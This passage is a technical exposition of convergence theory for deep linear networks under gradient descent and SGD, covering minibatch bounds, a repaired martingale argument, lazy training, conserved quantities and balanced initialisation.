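Zou and colleagues compared ordinary identity maps, modified identity maps and Gaussian random maps as fixed outer layers. They used the same 10-dimensional data as in their comparison with standard networks, with labels equal to −X plus noise. The networks had 10 hidden layers, of width 40 in one set of runs and 200 in the other.

With layers of either 40 or 200 units, gradient descent got stuck with the ordinary identity maps and converged with the modified identity maps and the random ones. It converged slightly faster with the modified identity maps than with the random ones, which Zou and colleagues attribute to a smaller initial loss. The extra width didn't help the ordinary identity maps because only 10 units per layer were ever active.

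On this data, a network that outputs zero on every example has a loss of about 5,050, roughly a hundred times the minimum F*. Gradient descent from the ordinary identity start moves toward the zero map and stalls there, near a saddle. The modified identity start begins training at the zero map, with the same loss, but it is not near a saddle. Its hidden layers all equal the identity, and its gradient is large.

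The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues applies only approximately to this experiment. Because of the noise and the finite sample, the least-squares solution is not exactly symmetric and the inputs are not exactly white, so the layers could eventually drift apart and let gradient descent escape the saddle. But with ten layers the saddle is extremely flat, and the runs showed no sign of escape.

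## Stochastic gradient descent and the return of the sample size

The convergence theorems so far assume that every step uses the full gradient. Zou and colleagues also proved convergence for minibatches of b examples, on the same linear residual network with fixed outer layers A and B. Their minibatch bounds are much weaker, and the width they require grows with the number of training examples.

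### What minibatch noise breaks

A minibatch step can raise the training loss however small the step size is. For example, linear regression with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and labels −1 and 3 has a loss of 5 at Θ = 0. A full gradient step with step size 0.1 lowers the loss to 3.85. With b = 1 and the same step size, drawing the first example moves both predictions from 0 to −0.2, which is closer to −1 but further from 3, and the loss rises to 5.44. Drawing the second example lowers the loss to 2.9. The average of the two outcomes is 4.17, so SGD still makes progress on average.

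The proof for full gradients summed a geometric series of step lengths to show that every hidden matrix stays within distance 0.5/L of zero, where the PL inequality holds. With minibatches, the gap F − F* can grow, and the gradient estimate can be large even where the gap is zero. The weights might then leave this region, and progress is not guaranteed outside it.

The contradictory pair from earlier, for which the map x ↦ θx has loss θ² + 1, shows what happens near the minimum. With b = 1, each step of SGD is

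$$\theta(t+1) = (1-2\eta)\,\theta(t) \pm 2\eta ,$$

with either sign equally likely. Even at the optimum θ = 0, the next step moves away by 2η. The average gap settles at η/(1 − η) instead of zero, so getting within ε takes a step size of about ε and on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) steps. Full gradient descent with step size 1/2 gets there in one step.

This problem disappears when the data are realisable, i.e. when F* = 0. The loss is a sum of squared errors, so it is zero only if the error on every example is zero. Each example's gradient contains that example's error as a factor, so every minibatch gradient is also zero at a minimum. Near a minimum, the noise shrinks in proportion to the remaining error.

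Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find the same split in a continuous-time model of SGD with small starting weights. They assume whitened inputs and weights that are balanced and aligned with the singular vectors of the target map. The long-run distribution of each learned singular value is a single point when there is no label noise, and roughly a Boltzmann distribution when there is, with the probability of a value falling exponentially as its loss increases.

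### Two theorems for minibatches

Recall that p is the product of the smallest singular values of A and B, and q the product of their largest. For arbitrary data, the theorem of Zou and colleagues requires

$$\frac{p^2}{q}\;\ge\; C\,\frac nb\cdot\frac{\|X\|\,\sqrt{F(0)}}{\sigma_r(X)^2}\cdot\log\frac{F(0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Unlike the condition for full gradients, this one includes the factor n/b and a logarithm, and it has F(0) in place of F(0) − F*. The step size must also be small, in particular at most proportional to ε/F*. Then, with probability at least 1/2 over the choice of minibatches, at least one of the first T iterates has a loss of at most F* + ε. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the last iterate, so you would have to evaluate the full loss along the way to find one that qualifies. Running about log(1/δ) independent copies raises the probability to 1 − δ.

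For realisable data, the condition is the same without the logarithm, and the conclusion is much stronger. With probability at least 1 − δ, every step t up to a chosen horizon T satisfies

$$F(t)\;\le\;2F(0)\,(1-\rho)^t,\qquad \rho=\frac{\eta L\,p^2\sigma_r(X)^2}{e},$$

which is the full-gradient rate with an extra factor of 2 in front. Bassily, Belkin and Ma had proved exponential convergence of SGD in this zero-loss setting for losses that satisfy the PL inequality, in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning* (2018). For a deep linear network, the inequality holds only in part of the weight space, so one also has to show that SGD stays there.

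With Gaussian outer layers, the guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constants, most logarithms, and the minimum width of about d + k.

| Gradients and data | Sufficient width | Number of steps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, any data | k r κ² | κ log(1/ε) | every step, high probability |
| minibatch, any data | k r κ² log²(1/ε) · n²/b² | κ² (1/ε) log(1/ε) · n/b | some iterate, probability 1/2 |
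| minibatch, realisable data | k r κ² · n²/b² | κ² log(1/ε) · n²/b² | every step up to T, high probability |

(The appendix prints b/n where the width should have n²/b². The theorems themselves give n²/b², as in the table.)

So the sufficient width is independent of the sample size for full gradients, apart from the removable logarithm, but not for small batches. With k = r = κ = 10 and 1,000 examples, it rises from 10⁴ for full gradients to 10⁸ for batches of size b = 10. For fixed b, it grows like n², as fast as some of the bounds for ReLU networks.

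The bounds also give no reason to prefer minibatches. On realisable data, the bound in the table is κ²·n²/b single-example gradient evaluations with minibatches and κ·n with full gradients. The minibatch bound is 1,000 times as large in this example, which is surely pessimistic, since people use minibatches to save computation.

The bounds also do not reduce to the full-gradient ones when b = n. Each batch then contains every example, so there is no noise, but the bound on the number of steps still has a factor of κ², and for general data it still grows like 1/ε. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by (n − b)/(n − 1), which is zero at b = n, but Zou and colleagues bound this factor by 1.

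### Where the factor comes from

The minibatch gradient for layer l is

$$G_l=\frac nb\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla_{W_l}\ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i. To bound its length, Zou and colleagues use the fact that a batch is a subset of the data. The spectral norm of its inputs is at most ‖X‖, and its loss is at most F. The multiplier n/b remains, which gives

$$\|G_l\|_F^2\;\le\;2e\,\frac{n^2}{b^2}\,q^2\|X\|^2\,F .$$

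The factor n²/b² allows for a batch that contains all of the loss and the full spectral norm of the data. A typical batch, if it is not too small, contains about b/n of both the loss and ‖X‖², which would cancel this factor.

The path-length argument then adds up worst-case steps. On realisable data, the loss decays geometrically on almost every run, so the lengths again form a geometric series, but each term is n/b times larger than before. For the weights to stay within 0.5/L of zero, p²/q must therefore be n/b times larger. With Gaussian outer layers, p²/q grows like m and √F(0) like √m, so the width must grow by a factor of (n/b)².

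On general data the series doesn't converge, because F cannot fall below F*. Zou and colleagues simply multiply the number of steps by the largest possible step, using a bound of 2F(0) on the loss throughout. The step size cancels in this product, since

$$\eta T=\frac{e}{L\,p^2\sigma_r(X)^2}\,\log\frac{F(0)-F^*}{\varepsilon}$$

up to a constant, but the logarithm stays. This is why the required width increases with the accuracy one wants, which never happened with full gradients.

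The 1/ε in the number of steps has a different source, the average effect of one step. As long as the weights are in the region and the step size is small enough,

$$\mathbb E\big[F(t+1)-F^*\big]\;\le\;\big(1-\tfrac43\rho\big)\big(F(t)-F^*\big)+2e^2\eta^2L^2\,\frac nb\,q^4\|X\|^2x_{\max}^2\,F^* ,$$

where the expectation is over the next minibatch and $x_{\max}$ is the length of the longest input. The last term is the noise that remains at the minimum. It is proportional to η², while the progress per step is proportional to η, so the gap levels off at a height proportional to ηF*. Getting below ε takes a step size proportional to ε/F*, and the number of steps grows like F*/ε. (The corollary treats F* as a constant.) Here n/b comes from the average squared length of $G_l$ and not from its worst case, so it appears only to the first power.

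### Following the logarithm of the loss

The inequality for the average holds only while the weights are in the region, and they stay there only if the loss remains suitably bounded during the run. Zou and colleagues therefore bound the loss on individual runs by tracking log F.

On realisable data, the average loss after a step is at most (1 − 4ρ/3) times the current loss. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

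$$\mathbb E\big[\log F(t+1)\big]\;\le\;\log F(t)-\tfrac43\rho .$$

The process $S_t=\log F(t)+\tfrac43\rho t$ is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value. Azuma's inequality says that if no step changes such a process by more than c, then after t steps it has risen by more than $c\sqrt{2t\log(1/\delta')}$ with probability at most δ′. Outside that event,

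$$\log F(t)\;\le\;\log F(0)-\tfrac43\rho t+c\sqrt{2t\log(1/\delta')} .$$

The downward drift grows like t, while the fluctuations grow only like √t. The fluctuations therefore exceed a quarter of the drift by at most $3c^2\log(1/\delta')/(2\rho)$. Both c and ρ are proportional to η, so this bound is too, and a small enough η brings it below log 2, which gives the factor of 2 in the theorem. Taking δ′ = δ/T makes the bound hold for all T steps at once.

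Since c is proportional to ηn/b, the excess is proportional to ηn²/b². The step size must therefore shrink like b²/n², which multiplies the number of steps by n²/b².

The published proof has a gap here because it bounds the increments of $S_t$ only from above, while Azuma's inequality requires bounds on both sides. For example, a process that rises by c with probability 1000/1001 and falls by 1,000c otherwise has an average change of zero, but the probability that it has risen by 100c after 100 steps is about 90%. Applying Azuma's inequality with c as the bound would put the probability of a rise of more than about 30c at no more than 1%. With SGD, the loss might similarly rise slightly at most steps and occasionally fall sharply in a single step, while still satisfying the bound on the average change.

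One can rule this out with an estimate from the same paper. If the weights are in the region before and after a step, the outputs on the training data move by at most

$$\sqrt e\;q\|X\|\;\eta\sum_l\|G_l\|_F\;\le\;s\,\sqrt{2F(t)},\qquad s=e\,\eta L\,\frac nb\,q^2\|X\|^2 ,$$

where the inequality uses the worst-case bound on $G_l$. The error matrix has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{2F(t)}$, so its norm changes by at most a fraction s in either direction:

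$$(1-s)^2F(t)\;\le\;F(t+1)\;\le\;(1+s)^2F(t) .$$

The proof already assumes that s ≤ 1/2. Under this assumption, log F increases or decreases by at most 3s, which is the upper bound that Zou and colleagues use, so the theorem holds with their constants. At the theorem's step size, s is at most about 0.001, which is far too small for a sudden collapse.

For general data, the repair needs one more change. The paper multiplies F by an indicator that becomes zero once some iterate comes close enough to F*, which sends the logarithm to minus infinity. Freezing the process at that moment instead keeps its increments within ±3s.

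Ville's inequality can also replace Azuma's. On realisable data, and as long as the weights are in the region, $F(t)/(1-\rho)^t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. This gives $F(t)\le(1-\rho)^tF(0)/\delta$ for all t at once, with no horizon T and no bound on the increments. Lugosi and Nualart (2024) use the continuous-time version of this argument in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*.

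### Does the width have to grow with n?

The network probably doesn't need to be wider just because the sample is larger. Suppose we repeat every example N times, keep the minibatch size b fixed, and divide the step size by N. For large N, each minibatch looks like b independent draws from the original data, so training hardly depends on N. But the sufficient width in the table grows like N².

A small change to the proof removes the factor. Write $e_i$ for the error on example i. The length of $G_l$ is at most √e·q·(n/b) times the sum of $\|e_i\|\,\|x_i\|$ over the batch. Each example is in the batch with probability b/n, so averaging over batches cancels the n/b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

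$$\mathbb E\,\|G_l\|_F\;\le\;\sqrt e\,q\sum_{i=1}^n\|e_i\|\,\|x_i\|\;\le\;\sqrt{2e}\,q\,\|X\|_F\,\sqrt F\;=\;\sqrt{\tilde r}\cdot\sqrt{2e}\,q\,\|X\|\,\sqrt F ,$$

where $\tilde r\le r$ is again the stable rank. The worst-case bound has n/b in place of $\sqrt{\tilde r}$.

On realisable data, the average loss decays geometrically while the weights are in the region, so the average path length is at most $\sqrt{\tilde r}$ times the bound for full gradients. By Markov's inequality, a path is more than 1/δ times as long as the average with probability at most δ. Multiplying the full-gradient width by a factor of order $\tilde r/\delta^2$ therefore keeps the weights in the region with probability 1 − δ, for any n and b. The worst-case bound is still useful for ensuring that a single step from well inside the region cannot leave it, but this limits the step size, not the width.

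For general data the same replacement works, and the factor log²(1/ε) stays. The dependence on δ gets worse, but one can set δ to a constant such as 1/4 and run several copies. In the example with r = 10, the extra factor is then at most a constant times 160, regardless of the number of examples.

Results for other models support the same conclusion. Lugosi and Nualart replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation, in which the weights follow the gradient with added Gaussian noise, which has the same covariance as a single-example gradient. They apply this equation to deep linear networks with one output and realisable data. The first layer starts at zero and all other weights start positive. If the last layer's weights are large enough and the noise is weak enough, the weights converge to a global minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

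The thresholds depend on the input distribution, the target, the starting weights, the depth and the number of parameters, but not on a sample size, and the hidden layers can have any width. The result relies on the scale of the last layer, much as it relied on the factor α for separate input and output units. The theorem does not cover the discrete steps of real minibatch training. It uses Gaussian noise in continuous time, which moves the weights along a continuous path, so they cannot jump out of the region in one step as they could after an unlucky batch.

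General theorems for discrete SGD depend less favourably on n. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) proves exponential convergence under a local PL inequality, which must hold in a ball of radius proportional to n/δ. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition* (An and Lu, 2023) assumes less but proves convergence only with some positive probability. On the other hand, *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) uses martingale arguments to show that SGD stays in a small neighbourhood of its starting point even at fairly large step sizes.

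The factor κ² in the number of steps could probably be reduced too. For ordinary linear regression on realisable data with inputs of equal length, SGD needs on the order of $(1+\tilde r/b)\,\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. The proof tracks the squared distance to the solution instead of the loss. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023) gives conditions under which the number of SGD steps is also proportional to κ for non-convex problems with zero minimum loss, even if the conditions hold only locally. A similar argument might remove a factor of κ for deep linear networks.

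### Convergence with probability one

All these results leave some chance of failure, and the discrete ones for deep linear networks require a special start. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (2026), Nguegnang, Bah, Rauhut and Terstiege allow any start and any layer widths, and prove convergence with probability one. In exchange, they change the loss and settle for critical points. They minimise

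$$\tfrac1n F(W_1,\dots,W_L)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac12\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2\Big)^{\beta},\qquad \beta\ge L ,$$

with step sizes that decrease like those in classical stochastic approximation. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the run can travel as far as it needs to, while their squares have a finite sum. A step size proportional to 1/(t + 1) satisfies both conditions.

The penalty keeps the weights bounded. Let R be the norm of all the weights. The gradient of the data term grows at most like $R^{2L-1}$, because the output is a product of L layers and the loss squares it. The penalty's gradient grows like $R^{2\beta-1}$ and points back towards zero. When β > L, the penalty's gradient therefore dominates outside some radius M for every possible minibatch. A small enough step from outside M then cannot increase the norm, and a step from inside can exceed M by at most a fixed amount. When β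 = L, the two gradients grow equally fast, so λ has to exceed a threshold that depends on the data.

Once the weights are bounded, the proof compares SGD with gradient flow. It joins successive iterates by straight lines, with each step taking an amount of time equal to its step size. Over a time window of fixed length, the variance of the accumulated noise is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes in that window, which tends to zero as the window moves later. The curve therefore follows gradient flow more and more closely over such windows. Stochastic approximation theory calls such a curve an asymptotic pseudotrajectory.

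Gradient flow lowers the loss everywhere except at critical points, so the curve should settle there unless the small errors in tracking the flow carry it back uphill through a continuum of critical points. Sard's theorem rules out such a climb, because the values that a smooth function takes at its critical points form a set of measure zero. Nguegnang and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, the loss converges and both the gradient and the distance to the set of critical points tend to zero.

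The critical points include saddles, and the all-zero network is always one of them. Because β ≥ L, the penalty is negligible near zero and doesn't turn that saddle into a local minimum, whereas ordinary weight decay (β = 1) does in networks with three or more layers. The theorem doesn't guarantee that SGD avoids the saddle, and it gives no convergence rate. Even at the global minimum of the penalised loss, the data term is generally above F*/n.

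The theorem permits only tiny steps. In an experiment with three layers, 300 examples and batches of 30, the formula gives a first step of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The weights also stayed bounded in runs with a first step of 0.9 and β = 2, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Nguegnang and colleagues say that the problem without the penalty is still open because it is hard to show that the iterates stay bounded. This is compatible with the 2020 theorems of Zou and colleagues, which have no penalty. Those theorems assume that the outer layers are wide or suitably scaled and that all the hidden weights start at zero, and they cover only a finite number of steps. They also allow a small probability of failure and don't describe how the weights behave when that happens.

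A result with probability one has to cover those rare runs, which could diverge without a penalty. In the two-weight example with loss ½(ab − 1)², even full gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1 diverges if both weights start at the same value above about 4.6. The gradient grows like the cube of the weights, so each step overshoots by more than the last.

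## Guarantees that let the weights move far from their start

In most of the convergence theorems so far, every layer stays close to its starting value. In Du and Hu's proof, a layer of norm about √m moves a distance that doesn't grow with m, and in the residual proof every hidden layer stays within 0.5/L of the identity. Proving convergence when the layers change by as much as their own size takes different arguments, most of which use quantities that gradient flow conserves.

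### The lazy regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the network behaves like its linearisation from beginning to end. Let h(w) be the vector of the network's outputs on the training data and $w_0$ the starting weights. The linearisation is

$$\bar h(w)=h(w_0)+Dh(w_0)(w-w_0),$$

where Dh is the derivative of h. Every smooth network stays close to its linearisation for the first few steps. In lazy training the two remain close until the end.

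To see when this happens, compare two effects of one small gradient step. The loss falls by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2/F$, while Dh changes by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|$. Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second. For the squared loss with labels y, this is roughly the condition

$$\Lambda=\|h(w_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}\;\ll\;1 .$$

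If the initial output is zero, multiplying the output by α divides Λ by α, because the numerator contains one second derivative, which grows like α, and the denominator grows like α².

The residual network with separate input and output units starts from zero output and has an output layer of scale α. There $\|Dh\|^2=L\alpha^2\|X\|^2$ and $\|D^2h\|\le L\alpha\|X\|$, so with the best linear predictions ΦX as labels,

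$$\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{\|\Phi X\|_F}{\alpha\,\|X\|}.$$

The convergence condition requires α to be at least $17.9\,\|X\|\,\|\Phi X\|_F/\sigma_r(X)^2$, which makes Λ at most 1/(17.9κ). The theorem therefore applies only well inside the lazy regime.

Width has a similar effect, but only with the right scaling. For two-layer networks with random starting weights, Chizat and colleagues show that Λ is at most of order 1/√m if the output is scaled by 1/√m, as in Du and Hu's network with two layers and one output. With 1/m scaling, the bound doesn't shrink as m grows, and the hidden layer can keep changing substantially even at infinite width.

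### What lazy training misses

Chizat and colleagues doubt that lazy training explains the success of practical networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made training lazy by multiplying the networks' output by 10⁷. A widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. A widened residual network reached 91.0% with ordinary training and 56.7% with lazy training. An existing method that trains only a linear classifier on fixed random features reached 84.2%.

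The lazy networks did not fit the training data well either. The lazy VGG-11 reached only 61.0% training accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary version. The researchers attribute this to a badly conditioned linearisation, which can make convergence far too slow to be useful even when it is guaranteed.

A deep linear network computes a linear map whether or not its training is lazy, but lazy training changes the order in which it learns. In the lazy regime, the network trains much like linear regression. When the weights start near zero, as Wendin and Altafini describe, it typically learns the singular values of the target one after another, from largest to smallest, with long plateaus between them. Proofs that rely on the weights staying near a well-conditioned initialization don't cover this kind of training.

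### What gradient flow conserves

The conservation law that several earlier arguments used follows from the gradient formula in a few lines. Write $G_i$ for the gradient of layer i. It contains the layers above, the error and the layers below, in that order. Multiplying $G_i$ by $W_i^\top$ on the right adds layer i to the lower product, and multiplying $G_{i+1}$ by $W_{i+1}^\top$ on the left adds layer i + 1 to the upper one. Both operations give the same matrix:

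$$G_iW_i^\top=(W_L\cdots W_{i+1})^\top E\,(W_i\cdots W_1X)^\top=W_{i+1}^\top G_{i+1}.$$

Under gradient flow, $W_i$ changes at the rate $-G_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_iW_i^\top\big)=-\big(G_iW_i^\top+W_iG_i^\top\big)=-\big(W_{i+1}^\top G_{i+1}+G_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}\big)=\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}\big),$$

and the difference

$$D_i=W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}-W_iW_i^\top$$

never changes. The argument makes no assumption about the data. Gradient descent with finite steps doesn't conserve $D_i$ exactly, but the first-order terms still cancel, and each step changes $D_i$ only by $\eta^2(G_{i+1}^\top G_{i+1}-G_iG_i^\top)$.

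The weights are balanced if every $D_i$ is zero. All layers then have the same non-zero singular values, which are the L-th roots of those of the product $\Theta=W_L\cdots W_1$. One can then write the motion of Θ without referring to the individual layers:

$$\frac{d\Theta}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}(\Theta\Theta^\top)^{\frac{L-j}{L}}\,(\Theta X-Y)X^\top\,(\Theta^\top\Theta)^{\frac{j-1}{L}} .$$

Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, give the resulting speeds for square matrices. Along the direction for a singular value σ of Θ, the factor multiplying the regression gradient is $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$. With ten layers, this factor is 63 times smaller at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1, which explains why training plateaus when it starts from small weights.

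*Learning deep linear neural networks* (Bah et al., 2019) shows that this equation is a gradient flow on the curved space of matrices of a fixed rank. From a balanced start, the rank of Θ therefore stays the same at all finite times, so if Θ is square and starts invertible, its determinant never changes sign. The identity start is balanced, which is another reason it cannot reach the target −1. The zero-output start reaches −1 because its last two layers are unbalanced.

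### Nearly balanced weights

Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved one of the first convergence rates for gradient descent at any depth. They assume whitened data and hidden layers at least min(d, k) wide. The starting weights must be nearly balanced, and for some c > 0 the starting product must satisfy

$$\|\Theta(0)-\Phi\|_F\;\le\;\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)-c .$$

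The distance from Φ to the nearest matrix of lower rank is $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)$, so the condition requires the initial loss to be smaller than the loss of any rank-deficient solution.

For whitened data, the loss gap is half the squared distance from Θ to Φ. Since the loss never rises, Θ stays within its initial distance of Φ, and its smallest singular value never falls below c. For exactly balanced weights, the equation for Θ then multiplies the regression gradient by a factor of at least $c^{2-2/L}$ in every direction, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2c^{2-2/L}t}$. Most of the full proof goes into finite steps and approximate balance. It allows each $D_i$ a Frobenius norm of up to $c^2/(256L^3\|\Phi\|_F^{2-2/L})$. At the largest permitted step size, the loss gap falls below ε within

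$$6144\,L^3\left(\frac{\|\Phi\|_F}{c}\right)^{6-4/L}\log\frac{F(0)-F^*}{\varepsilon}$$

steps.

In a three-layer network with one unit per layer, trained on the input 1 with label 1, equal weights whose product is 0.1 each start at about 0.46. They more than double during training, so the run is not lazy. With c = 0.1, the formula gives about 53 billion steps to reduce the loss a thousandfold, while gradient descent with step size 0.1 needs 24 steps. The theorem shows that the weights can move this far, but its step count is too large to be useful in practice.

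The condition on the initial loss is also restrictive. If both d and k are at least 2 and Φ has full rank, then $\|\Phi\|_F$ is at least $\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)$, so no initialization close to zero qualifies. With a single output, $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)$ equals ‖Φ‖, and a small random Θ(0) qualifies if it points at least slightly towards Φ, which happens with probability close to one half. With identity initialization, any target within a Frobenius distance of 0.5 of the identity qualifies, compared with about 0.056 for the general theorem of Zou and colleagues.

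Arora and colleagues get exact balance from a random start by drawing the whole product Θ(0) at random and splitting it evenly among the layers through its singular value decomposition. They compared this with drawing each layer independently from a Gaussian, using a regression task with 2,565 gas-sensor readings and 128 features. The networks had three or eight layers, with 32 units in each hidden layer. Both networks converged quickly from balanced starts at nearly every standard deviation tried, whereas independent starts gave fast training only within a limited range, which was narrower for the eight-layer network.

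### Convergence from almost every start

If one gives up on a rate, much weaker conditions are enough. Bah and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to a critical point from every start, for any depth and any layer widths, provided that $XX^\top$ is invertible. The loss cannot increase, which keeps Θ bounded. The conservation law then bounds the individual layers. Replacing $W_1W_1^\top$ by $W_2^\top W_2-D_1$, and continuing upwards through the network, turns $\Theta\Theta^\top$ into

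$$\Theta\Theta^\top=(W_LW_L^\top)^L+\text{terms of lower degree in the weights}.$$

If the layers grew without bound, the first term would dominate and Θ would grow too. A bounded gradient flow of an analytic function converges to a single critical point, by a theorem of Łojasiewicz.

One can remove the condition on $XX^\top$. The gradient with respect to $W_1$ has $X^\top$ as its last factor, so training never changes how $W_1$ acts on directions orthogonal to all the inputs. Restricted to the span of the inputs, the problem has $r = \operatorname{rank}(X)$ input dimensions and an invertible $XX^\top$.

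Convergence to a critical point can still mean convergence to a saddle. In *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) rule this out for two layers and almost all starting weights (the exceptions have volume zero). They assume that n ≥ d ≥ k, that there are at least k hidden units, that the inputs and labels have full row rank, and that the labels projected onto the row space of X have distinct singular values. They conjecture the same result for every depth.

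Bah and colleagues prove the two-layer result under weaker conditions. For deeper networks, they show that Θ converges from almost every starting point to the best fit among matrices of some fixed rank. That rank may be lower than the network allows, so the limit may still be a non-strict saddle of the kind Achour and colleagues described. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, extend the approach to gradient descent with finite steps. They fix a bounded set of starting weights and choose step sizes small enough for that set. Gradient descent then converges to a strict saddle only from a subset of volume zero.

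Why do these theorems give no rate? In the two-weight example with loss ½(ab − 1)², the starts that converge to the saddle at the origin are those with a + b = 0. They form a line, which has zero area. But the time needed from nearby starts grows like the logarithm of the inverse distance to this line, as it did for near-identity starts with the target −1, so starts that take longer than any given time fill a region of positive area. A rate has to depend on how far the start is from the exceptional set, and the proofs don't measure that distance. (For any depth, Chitour and colleagues do prove exponential convergence under an extra condition on the start.)

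### Two layers and the covariance of the weights

For two layers, this measure comes from the conserved difference. In 2023 Xu, Min and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges at a linear rate for two-layer networks of finite width from general starting weights. Their 2025 theorem, discussed earlier, covers almost all starting weights at width d + k. Zhang and Peyré use the conserved quantities to derive an explicit convergence rate.

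Their network divides its output by the width m. Hidden unit i has a vector $u_i$ of incoming weights and a vector $v_i$ of outgoing weights, and $\Theta=\frac1m\sum_iv_iu_i^\top$. Let $E=(\Theta X-Y)X^\top$ be the regression gradient. With time rescaled by a factor of m, gradient flow is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{pmatrix}=-G\begin{pmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0&E^\top\\E&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

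The same matrix G moves every unit, so it is enough to follow the covariance of the incoming and outgoing weights (without subtracting the mean),

$$\Sigma=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\begin{pmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_i\\v_i\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_{\text{in}}&\Theta^\top\\\Theta&\Sigma_{\text{out}}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{d\Sigma}{dt}=-(G\Sigma+\Sigma G).$$

Since G depends only on Θ, which is a block of Σ, this equation is closed in Σ. A matrix with d + k rows therefore determines the whole path of Θ, however many hidden units there are.

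The loss falls at a rate that depends on the two diagonal blocks:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}\;\le\;-\big(\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{\text{in}})+\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{\text{out}})\big)\,\|E\|_F^2 .$$

The PL inequality for regression gives $\|E\|_F^2 \ge 2\sigma_r(X)^2(F-F^*)$. It remains to bound the sum of the two eigenvalues away from zero.

Let J be the diagonal matrix with d entries of 1 followed by k entries of −1. Because G has only off-diagonal blocks, GJ + JG = 0. For any number a, the matrix Σ − aJ therefore obeys the same equation as Σ. This equation preserves positive semidefiniteness, so if Σ − aJ is positive semidefinite at the start, it remains so. Its upper left block is then also positive semidefinite, so $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_{\text{in}})$ never falls below a.

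Let $a_+$ be the largest a ≥ 0 for which Σ(0) − aJ is positive semidefinite, and $a_-$ the largest for which Σ(0) + aJ is. Zhang and Peyré call the sum $g=a_++a_-$ the support gap. It never changes during training, and

$$F(t)-F^*\;\le\;e^{-2g\,\sigma_r(X)^2t}\,\big(F(0)-F^*\big).$$

The only condition on the start is g > 0, and the bound holds for any inputs and labels. If Σ(0) is s² times the identity, then g = 2s².

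The gap can also be described in terms of the layers, because the non-zero eigenvalues of JΣ are those of $(W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2)/m$, the conserved difference with its sign reversed. At most d of them are positive and at most k are negative. The number $a_+$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue if there are exactly d of them, and zero otherwise. Likewise, $a_-$ is the smallest absolute value among the negative eigenvalues if there are exactly k of them, and zero otherwise. At width d + k, almost every start has d positive and k negative eigenvalues, and so a positive gap. But the gap can be arbitrarily small, so a theorem that covers almost all these starts cannot give a single rate that holds for all the starts it covers.

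#### The case of one input and one output

When d = k = 1, the covariance is a 2 by 2 matrix,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}p&\theta\\\theta&q\end{pmatrix},$$

where θ is the slope of the linear map that the network computes. Gradient flow conserves p − q and pq − θ². Together they determine the gap, $g^2=(p-q)^2+4(pq-\theta^2)$, and hence $p+q=\sqrt{g^2+4\theta^2}$. For a single input x = 1 with label Φ, the slope follows

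$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sqrt{g^2+4\theta^2}\;(\theta-\Phi).$$

This equation covers both regimes. In the lazy regime, g is much larger than |θ| throughout training, so the square root hardly changes and training follows linear regression. If g is small, the training speed depends on how much the network has already learned.

Let the target be −1. If training starts at p = q = 1 and θ = 0, the gap is 2, and both variances grow to 1.41. If it starts at p = q = 0.01 and θ = 0, the gap is 0.02, and the variances grow a hundredfold. The theorem's upper bound on the time this second run needs to cut the loss to a quarter is about 35 units, but the run takes about 2.6. The bound is loose because it uses the speed at θ = 0, the slowest possible point, for the whole run.

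A start can also stall. If every unit begins with equal incoming and outgoing weights and p = q = θ = 1, then g = 0 and

$$\theta(t)=\frac{1}{2e^{2t}-1},$$

which tends to zero and never becomes negative. (This is the mirror image of an example in the paper.) The two weights of each unit stay equal, so θ is an average of squares. Neither variance is zero at the start, so the trouble comes from the perfect correlation between the incoming and outgoing weights. Lowering θ(0) to 0.99 while keeping p = q = 1 raises the gap to 0.28, and the network then reaches −1.

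Even with a positive gap, a large step can prevent gradient descent from reaching a global minimum. For example, when the target is 1, p = q = 1 and θ = 0, a step of size 1 in the rescaled time makes the incoming and outgoing weights equal and sets θ to 2. The next step sets all weights to zero, where they remain.

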